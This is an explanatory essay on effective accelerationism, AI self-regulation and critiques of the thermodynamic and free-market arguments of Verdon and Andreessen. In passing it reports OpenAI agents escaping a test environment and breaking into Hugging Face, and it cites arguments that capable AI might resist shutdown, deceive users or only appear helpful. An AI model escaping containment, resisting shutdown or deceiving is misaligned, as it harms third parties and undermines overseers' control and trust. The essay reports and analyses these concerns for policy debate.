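# Effective accelerationism and the case for leaving AI to industry self-regulation

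## What effective accelerationism and self-regulation mean, and who supports them

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), is a movement of technologists and investors who want technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI), to advance as fast as markets allow. It began on Twitter in 2022 and became widely known in 2023, when some of Silicon Valley's most prominent investors adopted its name. Its supporters oppose nearly all regulation of AI. Many people outside the movement oppose some AI regulation for other reasons, and critics tend to treat the two groups as one.

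At a Canadian parliamentary committee hearing on an AI bill, the Conservative MP Michelle Rempel Garner asked two professors for a yes or no on effective accelerationism (transcript, openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #107 for Industry, Science and Technology*). She called it a "mantra" of Marc Andreessen and Yann LeCun, who she said want governments to stand aside and let the industry regulate itself. One professor answered "Absolutely no" and the other asked for wider consultation.

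Andreessen is a venture capitalist who co-founded the firm Andreessen Horowitz. LeCun is one of the founders of modern AI research and was formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. Their views differ, and neither is a case for self-regulation. Andreessen lists company self-restraint as an enemy in his best-known essay, and LeCun wants the law to regulate AI products that significantly affect people's rights. Whether companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) can be left to set their own rules is a separate question.

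### How the movement began

In May 2022 a Twitter user under the name Beff Jezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder, posted the words "Introducing effective accelerationism". Jezos and three other pseudonymous accounts published a newsletter about the idea that month. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, Jezos admits the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", a half-joking provocation.

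The name "effective accelerationism" is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists fear that advanced AI could lead to human extinction. "Accelerationism" goes back to the British philosopher Nick Land, who described capitalism as an autonomous force that is remaking society and wanted it to intensify. In a footnote to *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, beff, one of the founders, credits Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, but the notes base their case for speed on an argument from thermodynamics and evolution.

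The movement appealed to people partly because of its timing. In the spring of 2023, more than a thousand people, many of them AI researchers, signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause work for six months on anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Technologists do not usually campaign against their own inventions, and The New Atlantis interprets e/acc as a reaction to this loss of nerve. Supporters of e/acc call people who favor caution "decels", short for decelerationists. In an informal Twitter poll, e/acc supporters split about evenly between left and right, so the movement does not seem to have started as partisan.

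In December 2023 Forbes identified the man behind the Beff Jezos account as Guillaume Verdon, a former quantum computing engineer at Google who had founded the AI hardware start-up Extropic. That same month, Mollman (2023), in *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space*, noted that Andreessen and Garry Tan, the head of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, had added "e/acc" to their profiles on X (formerly Twitter). Andreessen had published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October, listing Beff Jezos among its "patron saints". According to 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*, the manifesto formalised a position that accounts like Verdon's had already expressed.

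### Five ways to govern frontier AI

The lightest arrangement has no AI-specific rules and relies on markets and existing law. Customers leave companies that sell bad products, and courts apply the law of fraud, liability and copyright to new cases involving AI. The founders of e/acc argue for roughly this arrangement. When a new technology arrives, beff writes, "letting the free market find how to extract utility" from it is the best way to proceed.

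Under industry self-regulation, companies write, apply and enforce their own rules, individually or through a joint body, and no law compels them to. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave an example in 2026 when he said that Meta had delayed its Muse AI agent over safety concerns and had not demanded that its rivals do the same. The reasoning, as reported in The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*, is that AI companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe. The weakness of this approach is that a company can drop the rules it has imposed on itself, and nobody outside can stop it.

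Under co-regulation, companies keep their own rules, but a public authority oversees them and can inspect, approve or punish. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed something close to this in September 2026. *To slow down or not*, in The Straits Times, reports that he wants an independent evaluator inside each frontier company to verify that it complies with safety requirements, and common safety standards among democratic countries. This falls short of co-regulation because a company is still regulating itself if it invites the evaluator in and the findings bind nobody. The plan becomes co-regulation once a government can act on what the evaluator reports.

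Application-level regulation sets rules for particular uses and products of AI, but not for research or the underlying models. For example, AMI Labs, the company LeCun set up when he left Meta, has a partnership with the health-technology firm Nabla. Fortune (2025) reports that the partnership will use AMI's models to develop systems that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could certify. Under application-level regulation, the FDA would examine the medical product but have no say in how AMI trained the underlying model.

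State regulation of development, at the far end of the range, means the government decides which models companies may build or release, and to whom. In June 2026 the White House suspended foreign users' access to two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, regardless of how those users intended to use them. This control on access was a fairly mild example of such regulation. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal, wants an "immediate, indefinite, international moratorium" on frontier development.

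These five do not form a perfect scale, because a rule's burden depends on who it applies to. Application-level regulation is a heavy burden for a hospital, but for a laboratory that trains models and sells no medical products, it is lighter than co-regulation because no one inspects the laboratory. This partly explains how LeCun can call for regulation and still strike people as an opponent of it.

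### Where the parties stand

Verdon and Andreessen come closest to wanting AI governed by markets and existing law alone. Andreessen does not seem to have retreated from his essay. Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) took listeners' questions about it in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, and their firm reissued the episode on 1 January 2026.

LeCun supports regulating applications of AI, and did so before e/acc existed. The Star's *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech* (2021) quotes him telling the news agency AFP in July 2021 that he was "generally in favour of regulating a particular application rather than a technology". CFA Institute's *AI Strategy After the LLM Boom* (2026) reports that he told a British parliamentary group in January 2026 that lawmakers should leave research and development alone but regulate any AI in actual use that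 could have "a big impact on people's rights". A strict accelerationist could accept leaving research and development alone, but not regulating AI in use.

LeCun seems never to have adopted or publicly rejected the e/acc label. His closest statement is a post on X from 21 October 2023, five days after Andreessen's manifesto appeared. LeCun (2023) praised an essay by the economics writer Noah Smith and called himself "a humanist who subscribes to both Positive and Normative forms of Active Techno-Optimism". Andreessen also uses the word techno-optimist, which probably explains some of the confusion about whether LeCun belongs to e/acc. But "humanist" fits poorly with e/acc as Verdon describes it. Writing as beff, Verdon says the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", and he counts himself among its post-humanists.

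LeCun also dislikes self-regulation as Anthropic practises it, because he objects to closed control by companies as well as governments. At the VivaTech conference in Paris in June 2026, he attacked both the White House's block on the two Claude models and Anthropic's decision to reserve its cybersecurity systems for a small group of large companies, according to Adnkronos' *Yann LeCun*. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* quotes him on the "superiority complex in the idea that only a few are capable of controlling AI".

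The frontier companies have moved towards outside oversight, some further than others. In June 2025 Amodei defended the right of American states to regulate AI by criticising a Senate proposal to bar them from doing so for ten years, as Fortune (2025) reported. By September 2026 he was asking the whole industry to slow down. That July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source models. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and its chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed Amodei's call. The Straits Times quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for them, which puts the company somewhere between self-regulation and co-regulation. Satya Nadella of Microsoft also supports evaluators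 inside the companies, but warns that a handful of firms must not end up running the oversight. Zuckerberg rejects an industry-wide slowdown and still favours self-regulation.

The Trump administration is hard to classify. It treats AI mainly as a contest with China, and Trump has called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax", yet his White House cut off access to Anthropic's models. That may be why a 404 Media headline called him the "decel president".

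### Why e/acc and self-regulation can conflict

Supporters of e/acc and defenders of self-regulation often oppose the same bill, but they disagree about what a company should do with the freedom it keeps. Defenders of self-regulation want the company to restrain itself voluntarily, while Andreessen's manifesto treats that habit as part of the problem. He writes of a sixty-year "mass demoralization campaign" against technology, and 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* reproduces his list of the names it has gone under. The list includes "existential risk" (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects), "trust and safety", "tech ethics", "social responsibility" and "risk management". Trust and safety staff write and enforce a platform's rules against abuse. Companies largely took up such work without a law requiring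 it, which makes it a clear example of self-regulation.

Andreessen's own circumstances complicate this. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) pointed out that his firm has a written code of ethics, and that he sat on the board of Meta, which employed a large trust and safety workforce. Axios took the quotation marks around his listed enemies as a hint that he does not object to the concepts themselves, and did not conclude that he favours fraud or deliberate harm. Bayeslord, one of the movement's four pseudonymous founders, has similarly written that "reliability engineering is valuable work" and that e/acc does not oppose research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

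One way to reconcile all this is to read e/acc as welcoming safety work that makes a product function and objecting to restraint that delays it. That reading seems fair, but the conflict remains. Several frontier companies publish a safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. If a framework ever requires a delay, a consistent accelerationist should want the company to promise less. Companies can also use their freedom from regulation to go slower, as OpenAI did when it paused its training run.

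### Externalities and regulatory capture

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who decides on it. Factory smoke is the textbook example. The Hugging Face break-in is a newer one, because OpenAI chose to run the test but the servers attacked belonged to another organisation. Amodei worries about the same thing on a larger scale. He warned in September that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Much of that damage would fall on people who had never dealt with the company responsible.

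Externalities are the main reason to doubt Zuckerberg's argument from incentives. A company has an incentive to prevent harm that would lose it customers, but its incentive to prevent harm to strangers depends on how far courts can identify the company and make it pay. But externalities can also be beneficial. When a company releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, other people gain from research they did not fund. A rule that stops the release prevents those gains along with any harm.

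Regulatory capture is the bending of regulation, with or without bribery, to serve the companies it should restrain. Suppose a licence to train large models costs ten million dollars in legal work and testing. A giant company can afford that and a start-up cannot, so the giant may lobby for the licence requirement and present it as responsible policy. David Sacks, formerly Trump's "AI czar", accuses Anthropic of something like this, saying it uses fear of AI to win rules that suit it (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026). LeCun made the same charge in November 2025, after Anthropic publicised an AI-powered cyberattack, telling a senator on X, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." Amodei replied to his critics in a long post in August 2026. According to Fortune (2026), he thinks people are presenting a false choice between regulation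 that concentrates power and the wide distribution of AI, including through open models.

A rule might enrich Anthropic and also prevent a disaster, so showing that Amodei would profit from regulation does not show that he is wrong about the risk. The objection about regulatory capture still has force, because a captured rule may enrich the company without preventing the disaster. Self-regulation has the same problem, since the companies write the rules from the start.

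### What the dispute turns on

Much of the disagreement is about facts. People who know the technology disagree about whether the danger is real. Krueger says that what AI companies are doing "could kill us all", while LeCun compares the security fears to the spam and scams that arrived with email, which engineers dealt with. They also disagree about whether companies restrain themselves when restraint is expensive. Zuckerberg can point to the Muse delay as evidence that they do, but Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic before resigning in 2026, accuses both of "gambling with our lives". Finally, they disagree about how much research and how many start-ups regulation prevents. This matters a great deal to LeCun's case and to Andreessen's, and economists can at least try to measure it in industries that were regulated earlier.

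Who should decide is a harder question, because surveys and elections can establish what the public wants but not how much its wishes should count against the judgement of the people who build the models. Verdon would leave the decision to competition. LeCun would let legislatures decide how AI is used and leave research to nobody in particular. Amodei would leave the decision to governments working with evaluators inside the companies.

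## The argument from physics and evolution

In July 2022 Verdon, writing as beff, set out the reasoning behind e/acc in the *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. He was founding Extropic at the time and had thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy, on his mind. In AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos* (2024), a recording of an online discussion, he recalls writing the notes for himself, as a way of looking at civilization the way he looked at a computer. They are a loose list of points, but they contain an argument, which runs roughly like this:

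1. Matter with energy flowing through it tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more of that energy and turns it into entropy (roughly, disorder). Beff calls this "dissipative adaptation" and credits the physicist Jeremy England. The universe therefore "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has become better at it.
2. Life is a product of this process. Living things replicate because more copies use up energy faster, and evolution is a special case of the same principle.
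3. Intelligence is a quicker version of it, which lets an organism spot useful patterns within its own lifetime. Consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale.
4. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. Capitalism moves resources towards the useful ones, so capitalism is a form of intelligence too.
5. Adaptation depends on variance, meaning differences between the competitors. The support for this is a theorem of the biologist Ronald Fisher.
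6. Top-down control fails, because planners have crude models and poor information, and because they suppress variance to make their job easier.
7. People should therefore follow the "will of the universe". They should speed the process up, leave new technology to the market and not mind whether the resulting intelligence is biological.

Someone could accept several of these and reject the rest. Premise 6, for instance, needs no physics at all.

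### What England's bound means

England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, asked how much heat a thing must give off in order to copy itself. His starting point is that any sequence of molecular movements could in principle run backwards. The more heat the sequence releases, the less likely the reverse becomes, and the likelihood falls exponentially. England averaged over all the sequences that lead from one copy of a replicator to two, and arrived at a lower bound:

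Q/T + ΔS ≥ ln(g/δ)

Here Q is the average heat released in making one copy, T is the temperature in units of energy, and ΔS is the change in entropy inside the system. On the right, g is the rate at which the replicator makes copies and δ is the rate at which a copy falls back into its ingredients. If copying is a thousand times faster than falling apart, the right side is about 6.9, and the left side must be at least that large.

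The inequality sets a minimum on the entropy a replicator must produce, given how fast it grows and how durable it is. It does not imply that a replicator producing more than this minimum is more likely to exist or spread. An electric heater, for example, gives off far more heat than a bacterium but never copies itself.

England's own examples suggest that dissipating less energy can be an advantage. In the 2012 preprint of his paper, he estimated that an *E. coli* bacterium gives off less than three times the minimum heat that physics allows, and he admired its efficiency. He also compared two molecules that might have carried the earliest genes. An RNA molecule that doubles every hour must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and its copying reaction supplies about 10. DNA lasts much longer, so its minimum is 16, more than the same reaction can supply. RNA could therefore have copied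 itself this way when DNA could not, because it needs to dissipate less.

Even the minimum may have little to do with how fast real organisms grow and die. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, points out that δ covers only the exact reversal of copying, in which a bacterium turns back into the sugar and oxygen that went into it. Real bacteria die by turning into something else, and no general law connects the speed of that process to the heat given off in copying. Kolchinsky put the observed death rate of *E. coli* into the formula and got a minimum of 7.6, while England's estimate of the entropy actually produced is about 330 billion. England's own minimum came within a factor of three of that estimate because it used the odds of every peptide bond in a cell breaking spontaneously, which nobody has ever observed. Kolchinsky accepts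 the general theory England worked from and rejects only this application of it.

Beff's phrase "dissipative adaptation" comes from a later and more speculative paper. England (2015), in *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly*, considered matter that an outside force keeps pushing, such as particles under a flickering light. Absorbed energy can carry the particles over a barrier into a new arrangement. If they then lose that energy as heat, they cannot easily go back. Over time the particles should accumulate changes that happened while they were absorbing energy well, and may end up looking adapted to the force. England offered this as a hypothesis for experimenters to test and cited some encouraging cases, including metal beads in oil that form branches under high voltage and so dissipate energy faster.

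This is closer to what beff needs, but England warned that a system with a history of absorbing energy will not necessarily go on absorbing it. A glass that resonates with a loud note, for example, may shatter. He added that dissipation need not increase over time, and that close to equilibrium a system settles into the state where its entropy production is lowest.

The phrase "exponentially favors" probably comes from the theorem behind both papers, which the physicist Gavin Crooks proved in 1999. It compares the likelihood of a sequence of events with that of the same sequence in reverse. When someone drops an egg, the fall and the splat release heat, and this is overwhelmingly more likely than the splattered egg reassembling itself. That doesn't mean an egg is more likely to be dropped than to stay intact. Verdon seems to treat the theorem as a ranking of different futures, which it does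 not provide on its own. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he said in December 2023 that configurations of matter better at "acquiring free energy and dissipating more heat are exponentially more likely".

The argument is weaker still when extended to economies. In *Dissipate to replicate*, Buchanan (2015) noted that societies use more energy as they grow, even while they become more efficient. He thought this fitted England's picture "at least crudely", but left open whether a general principle of thermodynamics explains it.

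### Fisher's theorem and what counts as fitness

Fisher's theorem is better supported than premise 1. In modern terms, the theorem is that natural selection raises a population's mean fitness at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness, where fitness is the rate at which a type multiplies.

Suppose a population has three groups of equal size with fitness 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The first group stays the same size each generation, and the third grows by 20%. Mean fitness is 1.1, and the groups differ from it by −0.1, 0 and 0.1, so the variance is (0.01 + 0 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.0067. One generation later, the groups make up 30.3%, 33.3% and 36.4% of the population, and mean fitness has risen by about 0.006 to about 1.106. The rise equals the variance divided by the original mean. If the fitnesses had been 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3, both the variance and the rise would have been four times as large.

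So Beff is right that more variance means faster adaptation, and right to worry about preserving it, because selection reduces it. In the example, the third group eventually takes over, the variance falls to zero, and the mean stays at 1.2 until somebody tries something new.

The problem is that fitness doesn't count the harm a group does to others. Suppose the three groups are companies, and the third grows fastest because it dumps waste in a river, doing 0.25 units of damage a year to people downstream for every unit of its size. Mean growth among the companies still rises by 0.006. But if the damage counts against growth, the mean falls from about 1.017 to 1.015, because the polluter now makes up more of the economy. Fisher's arithmetic is the same whether a company grows by inventing something or by harming other people. To get from "the market selects for growth" to "the market selects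 for what benefits civilization", beff needs a further premise, that companies pay for the harm they do.

Verdon also needs a further premise to get from variance to opposing regulation. Variance between competitors speeds up selection, but large swings over time can ruin any one of them. A company that grows by 50% one year and shrinks by 40% the next has average growth of 5% a year, but ends up 10% smaller. An experiment that could destroy every competitor at once is worse, because it could leave nothing to select from. Verdon seems to accept some version of this. According to the LessWrong post *my thoughts on the beff jezos connor leahy debate*, he conceded to Connor Leahy, an AI safety campaigner, that some technologies possibly should be banned.

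Regulation can increase variance. Beff says in a side note that he is excited by "network states", new political communities formed online that would try different systems of government and compete for members. By that reasoning, fifty American states with fifty AI laws are a useful experiment, and the ten-year ban on state AI regulation that Congress considered in 2025 would have ended it. A law that breaks up a monopoly also increases variance. Fisher's theorem supports a presumption against imposing one answer on everybody, which is much weaker than a presumption against rules.

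### From what happens to what ought to happen

Even if the physics were right and the universe did tend towards civilizations that use more and more energy, it would not follow that anyone should help. The philosopher David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that facts about what is the case do not, by themselves, imply what people ought to do.

A reader commenting under beff's notes offered an analogy. Your mother has cancer that her doctor could treat, but the doctor says it is the "will of the universe" that she die so that her nitrogen and phosphorus can nourish younger living things, and spends the appointment explaining nitrogen mineralization. Even if everything the doctor says about mineralization is correct, it gives no reason to withhold treatment.

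Verdon's most direct answer is to state the value as a premise. He told Fridman that the thermodynamic process produced us, "and that process is good and we should keep it going", and called this e/acc's core thesis. This repairs the logic, but thermodynamics cannot show that the process is good, and the same process also produced smallpox.

A second answer appeals to self-interest. Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that we can "align ourselves to that reality" or get left behind. This gives a reason to people who want to keep up, provided that they can and that whatever is advancing has a place for them. It is also hard to reconcile with his view that pessimism is dangerous because believing in a bad future makes it more likely. If pessimists can stop civilization from growing, then physics does not guarantee its growth.

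Verdon's best answer is a moral argument that doesn't depend on physics. A larger civilization could support many more people, and he thinks the present generation has a responsibility to those future humans to make the "greater grander future happen". The argument is a serious one, and many effective altruists hold a version of it, but they draw the opposite conclusion about speed. If future people matter this much, then losing all of them to an accident is about the worst thing that could happen, and a delay of some years to reduce that risk may be a small loss in comparison. Whether to accelerate then depends on how likely the accident is and how much a delay would reduce the risk.

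The debate with Leahy tested whether Verdon values energy use for its own sake. They discussed a device that could trigger the collapse of a "false vacuum", meaning empty space that is not in its most stable state. Physicists consider it possible that we live in one, and a collapse would destroy everything in its path. Verdon denied that e/acc is about maximizing entropy. The thread *C: You heard it, e/acc isn't about maximizing entropy* includes the suggestion that he should have given the aim as maximizing the rate at which free energy dissipates. It also includes the point that a vacuum collapse would dissipate an enormous amount of free energy, which makes it reasonable to ask Verdon about one. Nobody in e/acc wants a vacuum collapse, which suggests that they value a flourishing civilization and that energy use is a rough measure of it. The measure is reasonable for most of human history,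 but an accelerationist who uses it has to check, case by case, whether more energy and faster technology are still producing that flourishing.

It is hard to tell how literally Verdon means his cosmic language. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes a post he wrote as Beff Jezos, addressed to people who claim to be building an artificial god: "We're building the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us." He told Fridman that such talk is partly "meta-irony", which leaves people unsure whether the speaker is serious. He does seem serious about the physics itself. When he debated Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), thermodynamics and entropy took up much of the first half hour, according to the episode's chapter list.

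### Minds that are not human

The argument's most radical consequence is that humans have no special place. If intelligence matters because it captures energy and spreads, it makes no difference whether it runs on neurons or chips. Beff accepts this. He thinks "the light of consciousness/intelligence" will have to move to non-biological hardware to reach the stars, and that people should work directly on the move. He compares preferring human minds to believing that the sun goes round the earth, and says humans would never have emerged if every ancestral species had been scared of its successors.

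That remark could equally support the other side, because most of those ancestral species are extinct. A *Homo erectus* who could foresee *Homo sapiens* might reasonably have objected to being replaced, however impressive its successors.

A person could still welcome successors who had rich lives of their own, but AI might replace humans and feel nothing, leaving nobody to enjoy what it built across the galaxy. Beff replies that "zombie" intelligences would be at an evolutionary disadvantage against conscious ones. He offers no evidence for this, and it is hard to see how the mechanism would work. Competition acts on what a system does. Companies, for example, buy AI models because they write good code, whether or not they enjoy it. If two systems behave identically and only one is conscious, neither can outcompete the other. If consciousness does change behaviour, somebody would have to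 show that the change helps and that engineers could not get the same benefit some other way. Even if Beff is right about zombies, the conscious beings that win the competition need not be human.

By late 2023 Verdon was describing a gentler future. He told Fridman that humans would most likely augment themselves with AI and live alongside fully artificial minds. "We may dilute ourselves", he said, but everyone would be more prosperous. Fridman raised the view of Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, that natural selection favours AIs over humans and could end in human extinction. Verdon replied that the market already selects for AI that is useful to people, because the models that keep running are the ones people want to use. He compared this to the way humans bred wolves into dogs.

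This is probably the best reply available to him, and it is largely right for today's products. But it depends on humans continuing to do the breeding. Dogs are friendly because people decide which dogs have puppies. If AI agents come to run companies and buy services from other AI agents, the models that multiply will be those that suit these buyers, who may have little use for friendliness to humans. Breeders can also select only for traits they can observe. A model that only appears helpful will sell as well as one that is helpful, until users notice the difference.

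### The argument from limited knowledge

None of these objections defeats premise 6. Beff argues that a central authority sees only part of an economy, late and in simplified form, because information decays as it passes up a hierarchy. The authority's models are crude, and the system it wants to steer is chaotic, so small errors grow. If the people at the top are corrupt, everything below them suffers. An economist could make all these points without mentioning entropy. Friedrich Hayek made the central one long ago, and Andreessen relies on his version.

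In AlphaGrowth's recording, Verdon puts the argument plainly as "have some humility". He says the economy is already organizing itself and is probably better at allocating capital than whoever is asking to be put in charge. He also asks who would keep the central authority in check, a question he says AI safety advocates never answer.

The argument is strong against a government that wants to choose which AI research to fund or which products people need, but weaker against a simple rule, such as requiring companies to test a system before release. A legislature can write that rule without a model of the whole economy, just as it can require brakes on cars. Verdon also accepts the need for some rules. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he said that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, which would still require someone to write and enforce the liability law. He expects liability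 to make customers avoid unreliable products, and independent auditors to appear because buyers will want proof of reliability.

He also thinks a good organization needs upper levels. He told Fridman that a company of 10,000 people who all report to one chief executive would not work, even if the chief executive were an AI. He favors a hierarchy in which a programmer revises code every day, a manager checks in once a week, and the people above look further ahead in less detail. A regulator that sets a few broad requirements and leaves the engineering to companies would fit that description fairly well.

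The argument does not favour industry self-regulation either. A joint industry body that sets safety rules for every frontier company is also a central authority with limited information. Verdon distrusts concentrated control inside companies as well. He cites the OpenAI crisis of November 2023, when, as he tells it, a couple of board members had enough power to bring down the whole organization. His greatest fear is an alliance of large AI companies and government that keeps the technology from everyone else.

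Verdon refuses to estimate the probability that AI will kill most people because, he says, civilization is too chaotic for anyone to forecast. In the same interview he says the laws of physics show that the future will be "better and grander statistically". If chaos rules out the first forecast, it also rules out the second, unless the physics does support his optimism.

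## Andreessen's argument for free markets in AI

Marc Andreessen wants roughly the same policy as Verdon, but he argues for it from economics rather than thermodynamics. In June 2023 his venture firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), published his essay "Why AI Will Save the World", and his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" followed in October. Most of his reasoning about AI is in the essay, and most of the economics behind it is in the manifesto.

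Andreessen argues roughly that more intelligence improves almost everything people care about, and that AI provides more intelligence. He expects free markets to find the best uses for AI and spread them to everyone, so he thinks people will die if AI is delayed. He considers most fears about AI a moral panic, which big companies are exploiting to get rules that keep out competitors. The remaining dangers, in his view, are criminals, whom existing law and defensive AI can deal with, and China, which must not win the AI race.

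### Intelligence and markets

*Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) starts from research finding that smarter people tend to do better at school and work, live longer and make better decisions about money. Andreessen says people have used intelligence to raise their standard of living about 10,000-fold over the past 4,000 years. He argues that AI would give everybody more of it. Every child would have a tutor, every scientist a collaborator and every political leader an adviser.

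Some of these gains are relative. If both sides in a lawsuit hire equally good AI lawyers, neither is more likely to win. Intelligence also helps people do whatever they are trying to do, including harm. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated Andreessen's essay, complained that its list of what intelligence has achieved leaves out weapons. He was especially doubtful that AI advisers would make wars less bloody, because armies do not usually kill people for lack of information. Human intelligence has still done far more good than harm, so his objection is a poor reason to go without AI, though it is a reason to ask what people will do with it.

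In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) bases his case for letting markets decide on Hayek's point that buyers and sellers know things no central planner can know, and that prices spread this knowledge. A seller who makes something nobody wants has to change or close. Andreessen also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of the value it produces. The rest goes to everyone else, so Andreessen calls innovation "inherently philanthropic".

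This is a largely correct account of why people are richer than their great-grandparents. But Nordhaus averaged over past innovations in an economy that already regulated drugs, aircraft and food, so his figure does not show that innovation must be free of regulation to benefit the public. It is also of little use for judging harm to people who neither make nor buy the product.

Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a product that would earn it $2 billion and give its customers another $98 billion in benefits, with a one in ten chance of doing $2 trillion of damage to third parties. The expected damage is $200 billion, twice the total benefit, so society would be better off without the product. But the company cannot lose more than the $10 billion it is worth, so its expected loss is $1 billion. That is less than the $2 billion it would earn, so launching is in its financial interest.

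Andreessen's manifesto quotes Adam Smith's remark that people get their dinner from the butcher's self-interest, not his kindness. Self-interest protects the butcher's customers, because they can go elsewhere, but it doesn't protect the people downstream of the slaughterhouse. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) questioned Andreessen's belief that markets "naturally" correct themselves and argued that he ignored or belittled evidence of the harm some technologies have done.

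### The cost of delay

Andreessen writes that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and in the manifesto's most notorious line he calls deaths that AI would have prevented "a form of murder". His examples of problems AI could fix include car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war.

About 60 million people die each year. If AI could eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would result in roughly six million preventable deaths, and nobody would know which ones they were. Axios thought that if Andreessen had stopped there, he would have made a powerful argument that slowing innovation is riskier than innovating.

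Vitalik Buterin, who debated Verdon in 2026, agrees with much of Andreessen's argument. He answered the manifesto in November 2023 with an essay, "My techno-optimism". Accelerationists, including Andreessen, and their critics both praised it, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that had Buterin on its podcast to discuss the essay. Buterin pointed out that life expectancy rose so much over the last century that even the world wars look like brief dips on the chart. He thinks the FDA is far too slow to approve drugs, and that delaying technology in general by even ten years would do enormous harm. He makes an exception for AI because he thinks it could become more capable than people and, in the worst case, kill everyone.

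Andreessen's word "murder" is wrong for a cautious regulator, who is trying to prevent deaths. It is also risky for an accelerationist to use, because if someone who delays a life-saving AI is responsible for the people it would have saved, someone who releases a dangerous AI early is responsible for the people it kills. Andreessen then has to compare the two groups, and the result depends on how much danger a delay removes. Economists have modelled this trade-off, but Andreessen avoids it by putting the danger at about zero.

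The number of deaths a rule might cause also depends on which AI it slows down. The software that stops a car from hitting a cyclist does not have to be a frontier model, so a rule on the few largest models might not delay it. The rule would lead to more deaths if those models turned out to be doing the medical research, which looks much more likely now than it did in 2023.

### Is the fear a moral panic?

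Andreessen says that every important technology, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic. His evidence is the Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old predictions of technological doom. Jacobs asked where the archive lists the pessimists who turned out to be right. Andreessen himself admits that many technologies did cause harm, and that a panic therefore does not prove there is nothing to worry about. This makes the history of panics weak evidence about whether fears of AI are justified.

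Many warnings about new technology have been correct. In the 1970s, for example, chemists warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators were destroying the ozone layer. Vitalik Buterin accepts Andreessen's idea that new technology often fixes the problems of old technology, but uses the ozone layer to argue that this does not happen automatically. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to phase out the gases, and solar panels became cheap after decades in which people worried about the climate and paid for research.

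Andreessen's main argument on extinction is that the idea of AI wiping out humanity is a "category error". He describes AI as mathematics and code that people build, own and control. In his view, it has no goals because it is not alive, and it will not come to life "any more than your toaster will".

This is the weakest argument in either essay. A chess program can capture your queen without being alive or wanting anything. Similarly, a system that pursues a target effectively can do harm without having any feelings about it. Buterin gives the standard reason for expecting trouble. Having more resources and not being switched off help with a very wide range of goals, so a capable enough system might compete with humans for resources and resist being switched off. This reasoning is speculative, as he says, but it does not assume that the machine is alive.

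Jacobs noticed that Andreessen calls the AI tutor "infinitely compassionate" when he lists AI's benefits, but compares AI to a toaster when he discusses its dangers. Andreessen could answer that the tutor only behaves compassionately and has no inner life, but by the same reasoning AI could behave dangerously without one.

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who had interviewed Andreessen earlier that year, wrote the best-known reply to the June essay. Patel agreed with much of it but objected to its treatment of misalignment, a model's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend. Andreessen's assurance that people build and control AI does little to address this risk, because people can lose control of things they built. Patel pointed out that the engineers at Chernobyl did not want a meltdown. Andreessen then blocked him on Twitter, according to *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*.

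Andreessen's better argument is that people who fear AI never say what would prove them wrong. He asks what their testable hypothesis is and how anyone would know they were getting close to the danger. These were good questions in June 2023. Since then, researchers have run many experiments on whether models deceive their users or resist oversight, and OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026. Experiments can therefore check predictions that follow from the worry, though none of this proves that AI will kill everybody. Andreessen has never said which results would change his mind.

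Much of the rest of Andreessen's essay is about people who worry about AI. He calls them an apocalypse cult and compares them to older sects that expected the end of the world. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply on the website of Point Nine, another venture firm, criticises him for psychoanalysing his opponents instead of answering them.

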